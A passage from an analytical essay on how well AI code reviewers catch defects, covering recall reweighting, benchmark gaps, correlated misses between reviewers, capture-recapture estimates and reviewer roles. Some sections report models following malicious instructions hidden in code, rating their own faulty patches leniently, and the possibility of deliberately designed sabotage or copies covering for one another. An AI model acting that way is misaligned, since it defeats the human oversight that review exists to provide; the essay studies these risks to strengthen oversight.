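| Interface | Values passed to a function in the wrong order | 53% | 47% |
| Control | A wrong condition for taking a branch | 57% | 43% |
| Data | Misuse of a data structure | 79% | 21% |
| Cosmetic | A misspelled message | 83% | 17% |

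These readers should find about 68% of the faults in a program where half are computation faults and half are initialisation faults, but about 34% where half are data faults and half are interface faults. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that they came from two groups of readers, one twice as good as the other.

The rates for individual fault types are uncertain because the experiment had 34 faults across six types, an average of fewer than six per type. Wagner also warns that a single study may not generalise.

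If recall for each type is known, reweighting gives an estimate for other code:

recall on new code = sum over all types of (share of the new code's defects × recall for that type)

If a project's faults are 20% computation, 40% interface and 40% data, the estimated detection rate is 0.2 × 71% + 0.4 × 47% + 0.4 × 21%, or about 41%.

The share of each defect type has to describe the defects present in the code, but an organisation usually knows only the ones somebody found. Suppose a program has 100 computation faults and 100 data faults, and readers find 71 and 21 of them. Computation faults then make up 77% of the recorded faults but only half of those present. Dividing each count by the recall for its type recovers the true mix, but a small error in a low recall figure makes the result badly wrong. If the recall for data faults were taken to be 10% instead of 21%, the estimate would be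 210 data faults instead of 100.

Reweighting also assumes that a data fault is as easy to find in the new project as in the old one. Predicting recall on the new code and then measuring it on a sample tests this assumption. If the predicted recall is 60% and the reviewer finds 20 of 50 known defects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, so the prediction was too high.

### How far reweighting falls short

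The best evidence on this comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. Each change contains a known bug. AI reviewers could explore the repository but were not told that the change contained a bug. A review counted as a hit if its five highest-ranked findings included the known bug.

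Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. In the open-source code, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 23% in the private code. The odds of catching a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds for a bug that required knowledge from elsewhere. If recall were, for example, 80% on visible bugs and 60% on the others, which roughly fits that ratio, the different mix of bugs would lower expected recall from 69% to 65%, a small part of the actual fall. The study itself attributes 20% of the gap to visibility.

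The rest may come from knowledge specific to the company, or from the models having trained on some of the public code.

All ten models also had lower recall on bugs that had escaped human reviewers than on bugs the reviewers had caught, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, found 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the escaped ones. A test built from human review comments is therefore likely to overstate how well an AI reviewer would find the defects that people miss.

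These two rates include the AI reviewer's recall on bugs that people had caught, which the Linux kernel test lacked. If human reviewers catch 60% of a project's known bugs, Opus 5 would catch 0.60 × 79.6% + 0.40 × 64.2%, or about 73%. It would catch more of the bugs than those reviewers if they caught less than about 76%. These estimates apply to everyday review in popular open-source projects, and only to bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

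A different mix of defects could reverse that ranking. In CRBugBench, people did relatively better on maintainability problems, and AI reviewers did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability failures.

### From human-written to AI-written code

If AI-written code had more defects than human-written code but of the same kinds, a reviewer's precision would rise and its recall would stay the same. Recall could change too if the kinds of defects were different.

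There is little sign that AI-written changes are generally more defective than human-written ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests opened by people and five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers reverted (undid) 11.5% of the human changes within 90 days of merging, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often.

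Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so the agents may have had easier work. But these results are mainly about how often changes go wrong, and a low revert rate doesn't rule out defects that are unusually hard to see.

There is stronger evidence that AI-written code has different defects from human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the functions' descriptions, using the same static-analysis tools on both. In Python, the tools raised 13,419 warnings of command injection (a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine) for the OpenAI model's code and 2,243 for human code. For failures to check unusual conditions, they raised 1,539 and 13,157. AI-written code had more security warnings than human code in Python and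 Java, but in C the human code had more of the severe ones.

These warnings are unconfirmed, and the main comparison used older models that wrote each function in isolation. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers triggered security warnings. They had picked tasks especially prone to problems, so this is not a typical rate. In real pull requests, Kraishan found possible security flaws in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. An organisation should therefore measure the mix in its own AI-written code instead of using one from a study.

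*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 types of problem in AI-written code, 50 of which were missing from earlier lists. Examples include calls to functions that don't exist and placeholder values that nobody replaced. The list is based on 914 code changes that appeared to repair AI mistakes, 299 conversations between developers and AI tools, and interviews with 20 users. It covers only problems that developers noticed and blamed on AI, and the study had no human comparison group. The list can't supply the shares for reweighting, but it can reveal types of defect that a test has left out.

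### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI has published figures for one reviewer on both human-written and AI-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written wholly by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests led to a change. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

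Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. The shares of comments acted on are weak support for that, because they leave out every defect the reviewer missed. If each flagged Codex pull request received one comment, and every resulting change fixed a real defect, the reviewer would have led to a repair in about 17 of every 100 Codex pull requests (36% flagged × 46% of comments acted on). Recall would then be 83% if 20 of the 100 had a defect, but 33% if 50 did.

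The gap between 46% and 53% could have several causes. The comments on AI-written code may be worse, or authors may understand that code less well and ignore correct comments. They may also discard a faulty AI-written change and ask for a new one, which would not count as acting on the comment.

Acceptance and recall can differ widely. Gemini Code Assist's comments were mostly useful, but its recall was 8.1%. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Despite that difference, either group could have had the higher recall.

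Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also ran a test that comes closer to measuring recall. They took issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, and measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. At every level, it found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in AI-written code. Its recall fell faster on AI-written code as the amount of computation decreased.

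A reviewer that does well on human-written code with a generous budget could therefore do noticeably worse on AI-written code with a smaller one. A test should use the budget the organisation will pay for in daily use. It isn't clear from the OpenAI result why AI-written code was harder to review. Its defects may be subtler, its changes may be larger, or it may be harder because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed it.

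Recall on all defects is probably lower, because the list contains only issues that an earlier model had found.

### From small to large changes

Recall was lower for large changes in CRBugBench. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of size multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.59, which would lower a reviewer's recall from 70% to about 58%. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and settings.

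The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on something in that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Giving them better search tools may therefore raise recall less than telling them how the code is supposed to behave.

The median open-source change in CRBugBench was 189 lines, compared with 24 at Google. The benchmark's overall recall may underestimate recall for a team that makes small changes and overestimate it for one that merges thousands of lines at once. Reporting recall separately for different change sizes would be more useful to both teams.

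The size of changes also complicates the comparison between human-written and AI-written code. In Kraishan's data, the median change was 52 lines for people, 63 for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. If recall is lower on Claude Code's changes, their length may be the reason, so a fair comparison has to use changes of similar size.

A benchmark should also match the purpose of the changes being reviewed. In CRBugBench, the odds of an AI reviewer finding a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature, other things being equal. The reviewers may have focused on whether the fix worked and less on what else it broke. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found words associated with bug fixes in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the human rate in the same projects. A reviewer's recall could therefore fall when an agent takes over maintenance work, even if the agent writes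 code exactly as a person would.

### From common to rare defects

Human reviewers may become less alert when defects are rare, but a run of clean changes can't have this effect on an AI reviewer that reads each change separately. The AI reviewer's detection rate for a rare defect is still hard to measure, because a test may contain hardly any examples of it.

Of the 174 defects that Pereira and colleagues used in CR-Bench-v2, 144 were structural, meaning errors of logic or control flow. One concerned memory, and none fell into the categories of security or concurrency (interference between parts of a program running at the same time). The best systems' 33% recall therefore can't be used to estimate how many security holes they would find.

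Even a large test can have too few examples of a rare defect type to measure recall for that type precisely. If a type makes up 1% of defects, a test with 500 defects will have about five examples of it. A reviewer that finds four of them could have a true recall for that type anywhere from 28% to 99%. Missing all five would lower its overall recall by only one percentage point.

An average detection rate that counts every problem equally gives little weight to rare types, which is a serious gap if a rare type does the most damage. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) looked at code quality problems in bug fixes by AI agents and found that actual bugs were less frequent than other issues but disproportionately severe.

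In Kumar and colleagues' study, all five models found about 70% of the security problems, but four of the five found none of the performance problems, such as a program that makes far too many database requests. The labels are unreliable and many of the samples were tiny, so the exact rates matter less than the broader point that a reviewer can have a respectable average and still miss every problem of one type.

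Testers can seed extra examples of the rare defect types that matter and report recall on them separately. If a reviewer finds all ten of ten independent examples, the tester can be 95% confident that the reviewer's recall on defects like those is at least 74%. Real defects of the same type may still be harder to find than planted ones.

### From one language or project to another

CRBugBench showed no significant difference in recall among Python, Java, C#, Rust and JavaScript/TypeScript after controlling for other factors. These are all popular languages with plenty of public code for models to train on, so the result may not extend to an obscure language or one a company developed in-house.

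Kumar and colleagues reported a language effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.49 on Go, 0.27 on TypeScript and 0.21 on Python, and they suggested that Go's simpler syntax makes bugs easier to identify. The share of real pull requests in each language's samples could produce the same ranking by itself. Every model scored far worse on real pull requests, which made up 19% of the Go samples, 30% of the TypeScript samples and 51% of the Python samples.

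A change of programming language can still alter the mix of defects. For example, memory errors are common in C and rare in Rust. Reweighting the detection rates by defect type works well for this problem, provided the test has enough examples of each type.

Differences between projects are harder to adjust for, as the results on private code showed. A test that draws heavily on one project can also look more general than it is. The web framework Django, for example, supplied 63 of the 174 defects in CR-Bench-v2.

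The spread of detection rates across projects is a better guide to the rate on the next project than the margin of error around the average. Suppose a reviewer finds 70%, 65%, 40% and 30% of the defects in four projects, with 100 defects in each. The average is 51%, with a margin of error of about five points if all 400 defects are treated as one sample. But two of the four projects were more than ten points below the average, so a rate of 35% on a fifth would not be surprising.

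### From one model version to the next

A measured recall rate can quickly become outdated when a vendor updates the model. In CRBugBench, recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July.

A newer model can have a better average than an older one and still miss bugs that the older one caught. In the study, these regressions were as high as 8.9% for some newer models, but at most 1.2% for Opus 5. Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) than on new features and bug fixes.

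When a new model misses bugs that the old model caught, some of those misses are due to chance, since the same model can catch a bug on one run and miss it on the next. To estimate how many, a tester can run the old model twice and count the bugs it caught only the first time. If the new model misses clearly more of the bugs from the first run than the old model's second run did, the tester should look at which types of defect it has started to miss.

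The effect of an instruction may not carry over from one model to another either. A prompt asking for more comprehensive findings raised the recall of Claude Opus 4.8 by about six percentage points, but it barely changed Opus 5's recall on bugs that people had caught and slightly lowered it on bugs that had escaped. An organisation should therefore rerun its test with the complete set-up whenever the model changes. It should also keep the test defects private.

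### Deliberate flaws

All these adjustments assume that nobody chose the defects with the reviewer in mind. Programmers make accidental bugs without regard to what a reviewer can see, so a good sample of past bugs is a reasonable guide to future ones. Someone who wants a flaw to get through has a reason to choose one that the reviewer is likely to miss.

For such an author, the reviewer's average recall matters less than its recall on the defects it handles worst. Basili and Selby's readers would find about 49% of the faults in an equal mix of the five non-cosmetic types. An author who knew their record could choose a data fault, a type of which they found only 21%. Some data faults are presumably even harder to find.

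A reviewer can average 95% recall and still miss every defect of one kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 5% of the defects in the test. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee any minimum recall for deliberately chosen flaws, because no test contains every possible flaw. Both limits also apply to human reviewers and to any figure obtained by reweighting accidental bugs.

A reviewer may catch deliberate flaws. The code's author may know little about the reviewer and can choose only flaws that serve their purpose. Some deliberate flaws may even be easier to spot than accidental ones, because the code has no innocent reason to be there. Recall on deliberate flaws depends on how much the author knows about the reviewer and how many different flaws would serve the author's purpose, and a test on accidental bugs doesn't measure either of these.

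An organisation that relies on review to catch sabotage needs a separate test, using flaws that a skilled person designed to escape that particular reviewer. A reviewer that does well on this test could still miss sabotage by an author who is more skilled or better informed than the tester.

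## When AI checks AI: estimating what every reviewer misses

An organisation whose AI reviewer misses half of all defects can add a second one that also misses half. Together they will usually miss more than a quarter of the defects, because the second reviewer tends to be worse at finding the defects the first one missed than at finding the rest. Multiplying the two miss rates, which gives a quarter, is correct only if the second reviewer is equally good at finding both.

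### Correlated misses

Two reviewers have correlated misses if they overlook the same defects more often than chance would produce. The size of the effect follows from the definition of correlation. For each defect, let M₁ be 1 if reviewer 1 misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for reviewer 2. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates, m₁ and m₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both reviewers miss the defect, so its average is the share of defects that both miss. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is this share minus m₁m₂, and their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability m and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives:

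share both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 50% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

If two reviewers each find half of all defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, each finds only a quarter of the defects the other missed. The same correlation increases the share of defects that both miss by a larger factor when the reviewers are better. If each misses 10% of defects, that share is more than five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

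Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder for everyone. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the easy defects and 80% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each reviewer misses 50% overall, but together they miss 4% of the easy defects and 64% of the hard ones, or 34% of the total. Wagner treats this as a covariance of difficulty, where difficulty is the probability that a technique misses a particular defect. The covariance can also be negative, as when the defects that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other, and the pair then misses only 16%.

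The earlier estimate of what the AI reviewer Sashiko adds to human review of the Linux kernel needs no correction for this, because Gushchin's team measured Sashiko's recall on bugs that people had missed.

### Programs that fail together

Safety engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

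Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and on two of those, eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

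The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Different backgrounds did not prevent shared faults. Those that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several.

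One of their possible explanations is that compilers and tests remove the unusual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, the same should happen in code review, with each check removing the defects that are easiest for it to catch and leaving a harder set for the next reviewer.

Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. They also warned that their result came from a single small program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes the idea's return now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

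Human reinspection shows a similar decline. In a study by Biffl and colleagues, inspectors found 46% of defects in the first inspection cycle and 21% in the second. If both figures are shares of the original defects, the second cycle found 39% of the 54% that remained, somewhat less than the first cycle's rate. If the 21% is a share of the remaining defects, the decline is much steeper. A likely cause is that the remaining defects are harder to find, though people may also read less carefully the second time. Second inspections were rare in practice. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

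### How alike language models' mistakes are

Language models learn from much of the same public text and code, so we might expect them to share misconceptions too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared origins.

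Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each with models from other developers. They also showed that models judge models similar to themselves more leniently. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate than the small Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the questions. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found this pattern in all nine judges.

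These results are a reason to worry about AI checking AI, but they don't measure how correlated reviewers' misses are in code review. A multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong answer, whereas two code reviewers fail together when neither reports a defect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did measure correlation, though on a language task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

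effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Human annotators did better on the same measure, with an effective number of 5.8. That comparison is biased toward people, because the majority vote of 100 human annotators decided which answers were right. Kohli also chose many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

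### Does a different model help?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing a model from another company, the usual remedy for shared errors, helped very little. The study compared how pairs drawn from 15 models judged true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

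Correlation accounted for only about half of the models' shared errors, and the rest came from their individual error rates. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so it is better to test a reviewer than to choose it by its maker. On average, disagreement between two models exposed only about two fifths of the better model's mistakes.

The closest experiment to code review is *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which used 30 items with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the items, and either a fresh session of the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed them. In one set of runs, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. That left 65 errors that neither model found, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.31.

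Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. But GPT-5.4 alone had found 64, so the mixed pair may have found more mainly because it included a better reviewer. On the 29 items where both comparisons were possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation between the two Claude reviews' misses was at least 0.35, so changing the model reduced it, but perhaps not by much. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts.

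The previous section gave Claude Opus 5's results on CRBugBench separately for bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed. Those results allow an estimate of the correlation between human and AI misses. If people caught 60% of the known bugs, the correlation is 0.17. It stays between about 0.14 and 0.17 for any human catch rate from 30% to 80%.

A human and an AI reviewer may therefore complement each other better than two AI reviewers do. The tests used different models and defects, so I would not put much weight on the gap between 0.17 and 0.31, but it is a good reason to measure both kinds of pair before replacing a human reviewer with another AI.

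### When a model reviews its own code

A model also judges its own code less accurately in the conversation where it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to repair bugs in real projects and rate the correctness of the results. Models rated a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time when they saw each patch in a fresh conversation, 92% when they rated it in the turn after writing it, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in one response. Guessing would give 50%. Rating in the same conversation mainly inflated the scores of faulty patches.

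In one security test, models followed malicious instructions hidden in the code they were working on and wrote insecure patches. A model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed it in the conversation where it was written. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias also mostly disappeared when the earlier turn contained code from another model. A tester who uses stored patches by other authors could therefore measure 99% for a tool that achieves about 90% on its own work. Some researchers worry that copies of a model might deliberately cover for one another, and Khullar and colleagues point out that this bias can have similar results without intent.

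A model's apparent preference for its own code may have more to do with style than authorship. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by the model DeepSeek 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's solutions to those problems, 63% and 64% of the time, so only part of the 75% looks like self-preference. After the researchers gave all the code the same surface style, no significant self-preference remained. The models in this experiment chose between two solutions, so it is weaker evidence than Khullar and colleagues' experiment about whether a model will find its own bugs.

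### The case for using the same model

Using one model to both write and review code can be useful because checking can be easier than writing. An author may have to search widely for a change that works, while a reviewer needs only one good counterexample to show that it doesn't. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI use the same underlying model for their coding agent and reviewer. They found that the reviewer could catch a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code.

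A fresh conversation also removes much of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a fresh session of Claude had the best score on the ten code items, with an F1 of 41%. GPT-5.4 scored 30% with the same prompt and 37% when it also saw the original request. When Claude reviewed the material again in the conversation where it had written it, it had the lowest overall score of any arrangement in the study.

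If reviewers miss very few faults, correlation between their misses can't add many faults that they all miss. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test of 12 models on computer-chip code in which all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Even if two of those 11 missed the same modules, at most 3.5% would be missed by both. However, the 12 models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and a reviewer can always reduce its misses by rejecting more.

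Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, but if the same model writes the code and the tests, a misreading of the requirement can end up in both. Suppose the requirement is a discount on orders of more than ten items, and the model takes this to include orders of exactly ten. The faulty code may then pass the model's tests. Tests give better protection when a person or another model writes them from the requirement, without seeing the code.

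### Capture-recapture

All these comparisons rely on a list of known defects. No such list exists for an ordinary change, but the overlap between two reviewers' findings can roughly indicate how many defects remain. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, and later see how many of a new catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small.

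Suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 in common. B has found 10 of A's 20, or half. If B is equally good at finding the others, B's 15 defects are half of the total, which must be 30:

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25, so an estimated 5 remain.

The formula fails if the reviewers find no defects in common, because it then divides by zero. It is also unstable when the overlap is small, which is why the Lucent team could not use it. A version by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. In this example, it gives 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1, or 29.5.

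The reviewers must work separately, and someone has to confirm their reports and match duplicates before calculating the estimate. False alarms that only one reviewer raises inflate the estimate. If five of A's 20 reports were false and B had not made them, the corrected total would be 15 × 15 ÷ 10, or 22.5. Treating two comments about the same defect as separate defects also makes the estimate too high.

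### Why the estimate is usually too low

If the program also contained 20 defects that neither reviewer could see, the counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be 30. Correlated misses have the same effect to a lesser degree, because they increase the overlap, which makes the review look more complete than it is.

| Example | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
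|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, correlation 0 | 40 and 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Invented, correlation 0.5 | 40 and 40 | 30 | 53 | 80 | 3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on planted errors | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| People and Claude Opus 5, per 100 known bugs | 60 and 73 | 48 | 92 | 100 | 7 | 14 |

The last row uses the CRBugBench rates and again assumes that people catch 60% of defects. The correlation there is weak, and the estimated total is only 8% too low. But oversight depends on how many defects remain, and the estimate of that number is less than half the true figure. For the two AI reviewers, it is about a quarter of the true figure.

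Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on calculations, they will find few defects in common, and the formula will give a high estimate of the number remaining even if the two have found nearly everything.

### How inspection researchers judged it

El-Emam and Laitenberger report that the only earlier experimental study of capture-recapture with two inspectors had concluded that none of the biological methods it tested was applicable. They argue that such studies set too strict a standard, because a manager only needs to know reliably whether to inspect the document again, not exactly how many defects it has.

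In one example, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and the estimation method underestimates the total as 24. The manager believes that the inspection caught 83% of the defects when it caught 67%. If the company's minimum is 57%, passing the document is still the right decision.

One study simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects in each of 48 situations, varying the inspectors' skill and how hard the defects were to find. Chapman's estimator led to the best decisions overall about whether to reinspect, and did better than the common practice of never reinspecting.

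Some cases in the same simulation would badly mislead a manager. In one, each inspector has a 72% chance of finding each of 20 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of ten very hard ones. On average, the pair finds 20 of the 30 defects, with about ten in common, and the estimated total is about 22. The inspection appears to have caught about 90% of the defects, but it actually caught two thirds. A company that requires at least 70%, the higher of the study's two limits, would wrongly pass the document.

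Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for showing that many defects remain than for showing that few do. If two reviewers looked for the same kinds of defect and their confirmed findings overlap little, the code probably still has many defects. A large overlap could mean that the code is nearly clean or that both reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

Gorbett and colleagues offer another way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models each accept both statements, they are both wrong about the false one. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for shared errors, but it misses every case where both models are consistently wrong. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check found 30% to 78% of the shared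 errors, depending on the dataset.

### Measuring the correlation

An organisation can estimate how much the failures of an AI author, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer overlap by testing all three on the same possible mistakes. The author fails by making the mistake, and a reviewer fails by missing it.

1. Collect programming tasks from private code, each with a specific mistake that somebody has made before.
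2. Have the AI author complete every task in the normal way, and record whether its code contains that mistake.
3. Give the AI reviewer a faulty version of every task by another programmer, in a fresh conversation. Give the same version to a human who has not seen the AI's comments.
4. For each pair, count the tasks on which both failed. Subtract the product of the two failure rates from the share of tasks on which both failed, then divide by the product of the standard deviations. The result is the correlation.
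5. Count the tasks on which all three failed. The correlations between pairs can't supply this number.
6. Test the AI reviewer again on the faulty code the AI author really wrote, using the deployed set-up, in case familiar style or a shared conversation makes it more lenient.

Suppose the author makes the mistake in 40 of 200 tasks, the AI reviewer misses it in 60 and the human misses it in 100. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 200, or six, tasks in which a mistake gets past all three. The organisation finds 14. The AI reviewer also missed 22 of the author's 40 mistakes, which gives a correlation between author and AI reviewer of 0.27, plus or minus roughly 0.14. More importantly, the AI reviewer misses 55% of this author's mistakes, but only 30% of those in the whole test.

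### Choosing another reviewer by what it adds

The best partner for an existing reviewer may not be the one with the highest recall. In this invented example, the existing reviewer has missed 40 of 100 defects:

| Candidate | Overall recall | Found among the 40 missed | Extra false alarms on 100 clean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reviewer, run again | 60% | 8 | 3 |
| Model A | 70% | 10 | 6 |
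| Model B | 50% | 18 | 6 |

Model B is the better choice to pair with another reviewer, even though Model A would be better on its own. The comparison should include a repeat run to show how much of the gain comes from having another try. A human reviewer or a static-analysis tool can also be a candidate.

The last column matters because another model has its own misconceptions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false positives to gaps or biases in their own knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool related to the author model as non-existent. The organisation can apply the earlier cost rule to a candidate's extra reports alone, since the existing reviewer already supplies the others.

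Forty missed defects are a small sample. Finding 18 of them is compatible with a true rate of 29% to 62%, and when several candidates are compared, the winner's lead is usually partly luck. The organisation should therefore test its choice on a new set of defects that the existing reviewer has missed.

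## Deciding what the reviewer may approve, and checking it in use

An AI reviewer can have one of three roles. An adviser comments on changes that people read in full anyway. A filter decides which changes people read before the merge. The other changes merge after tests and a formal sign-off, or wait for someone to read them later. A gate can approve a merge on its own.

The evidence each role needs depends on what happens when the reviewer overlooks a defect:

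| Role | If the AI misses a serious defect | Evidence the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A person still has a chance to find it before the merge | Comments that are worth the time they take, and a test in which people catch more with the AI than without it |
| Filter | A person has that chance only if the filter picked the change | The same, plus the share of serious defects in the changes nobody reads |
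| Gate | Only tests, audits and use can reveal it | An upper limit on the miss rate for each serious type of defect, a separate test with deliberate flaws, and monitoring that would reveal a failure quickly |

Few organisations seem to have written such requirements down. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

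Pereira and colleagues would keep AI reviewers as advisers because of their low recall, but whether a reviewer can safely approve changes also depends on what it reviews. A weak reviewer may do little harm if it approves only changes that rarely contain a serious defect, while a much better one could be dangerous if it approves changes to the code that checks passwords.

### A case with 10,000 changes a month

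Suppose coding agents write 10,000 changes a month, and 200 of them (2%) contain a serious defect. Human reviewers find 40% of the defects, the AI reviewer finds 50%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. About 120 defects escape each month if only human reviewers check the changes, and about 100 if only the AI does.

If people and the AI both review every change, both miss the same 37% of defects by the correlation formula, so about 75 defects escape. This assumes that authors repair every defect that either reviewer correctly reports. People find about 25 of the 100 defects the AI misses. If they trust the AI when it reports no defects and find only half as many, about 87 escape.

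An organisation that has the AI reviewer can also keep its human reviewers, so the alternative to removing them is using both. Compared with using both, the AI alone raises escapes from 75 (or 87 if people rely on the AI's clean results) to 100, although that is still fewer than the 120 with people alone. At 40 minutes a change, human reading takes about 6,700 hours a month, or roughly 260 hours for each defect that only people catch (530 if they rely on the AI's clean results). The reading is worthwhile if an escaped defect costs more than that much staff time.

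The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Escapes, AI alone | Escapes, both | Caught only by people | Hours of reading per defect caught only by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 75 | 25 | 260 |
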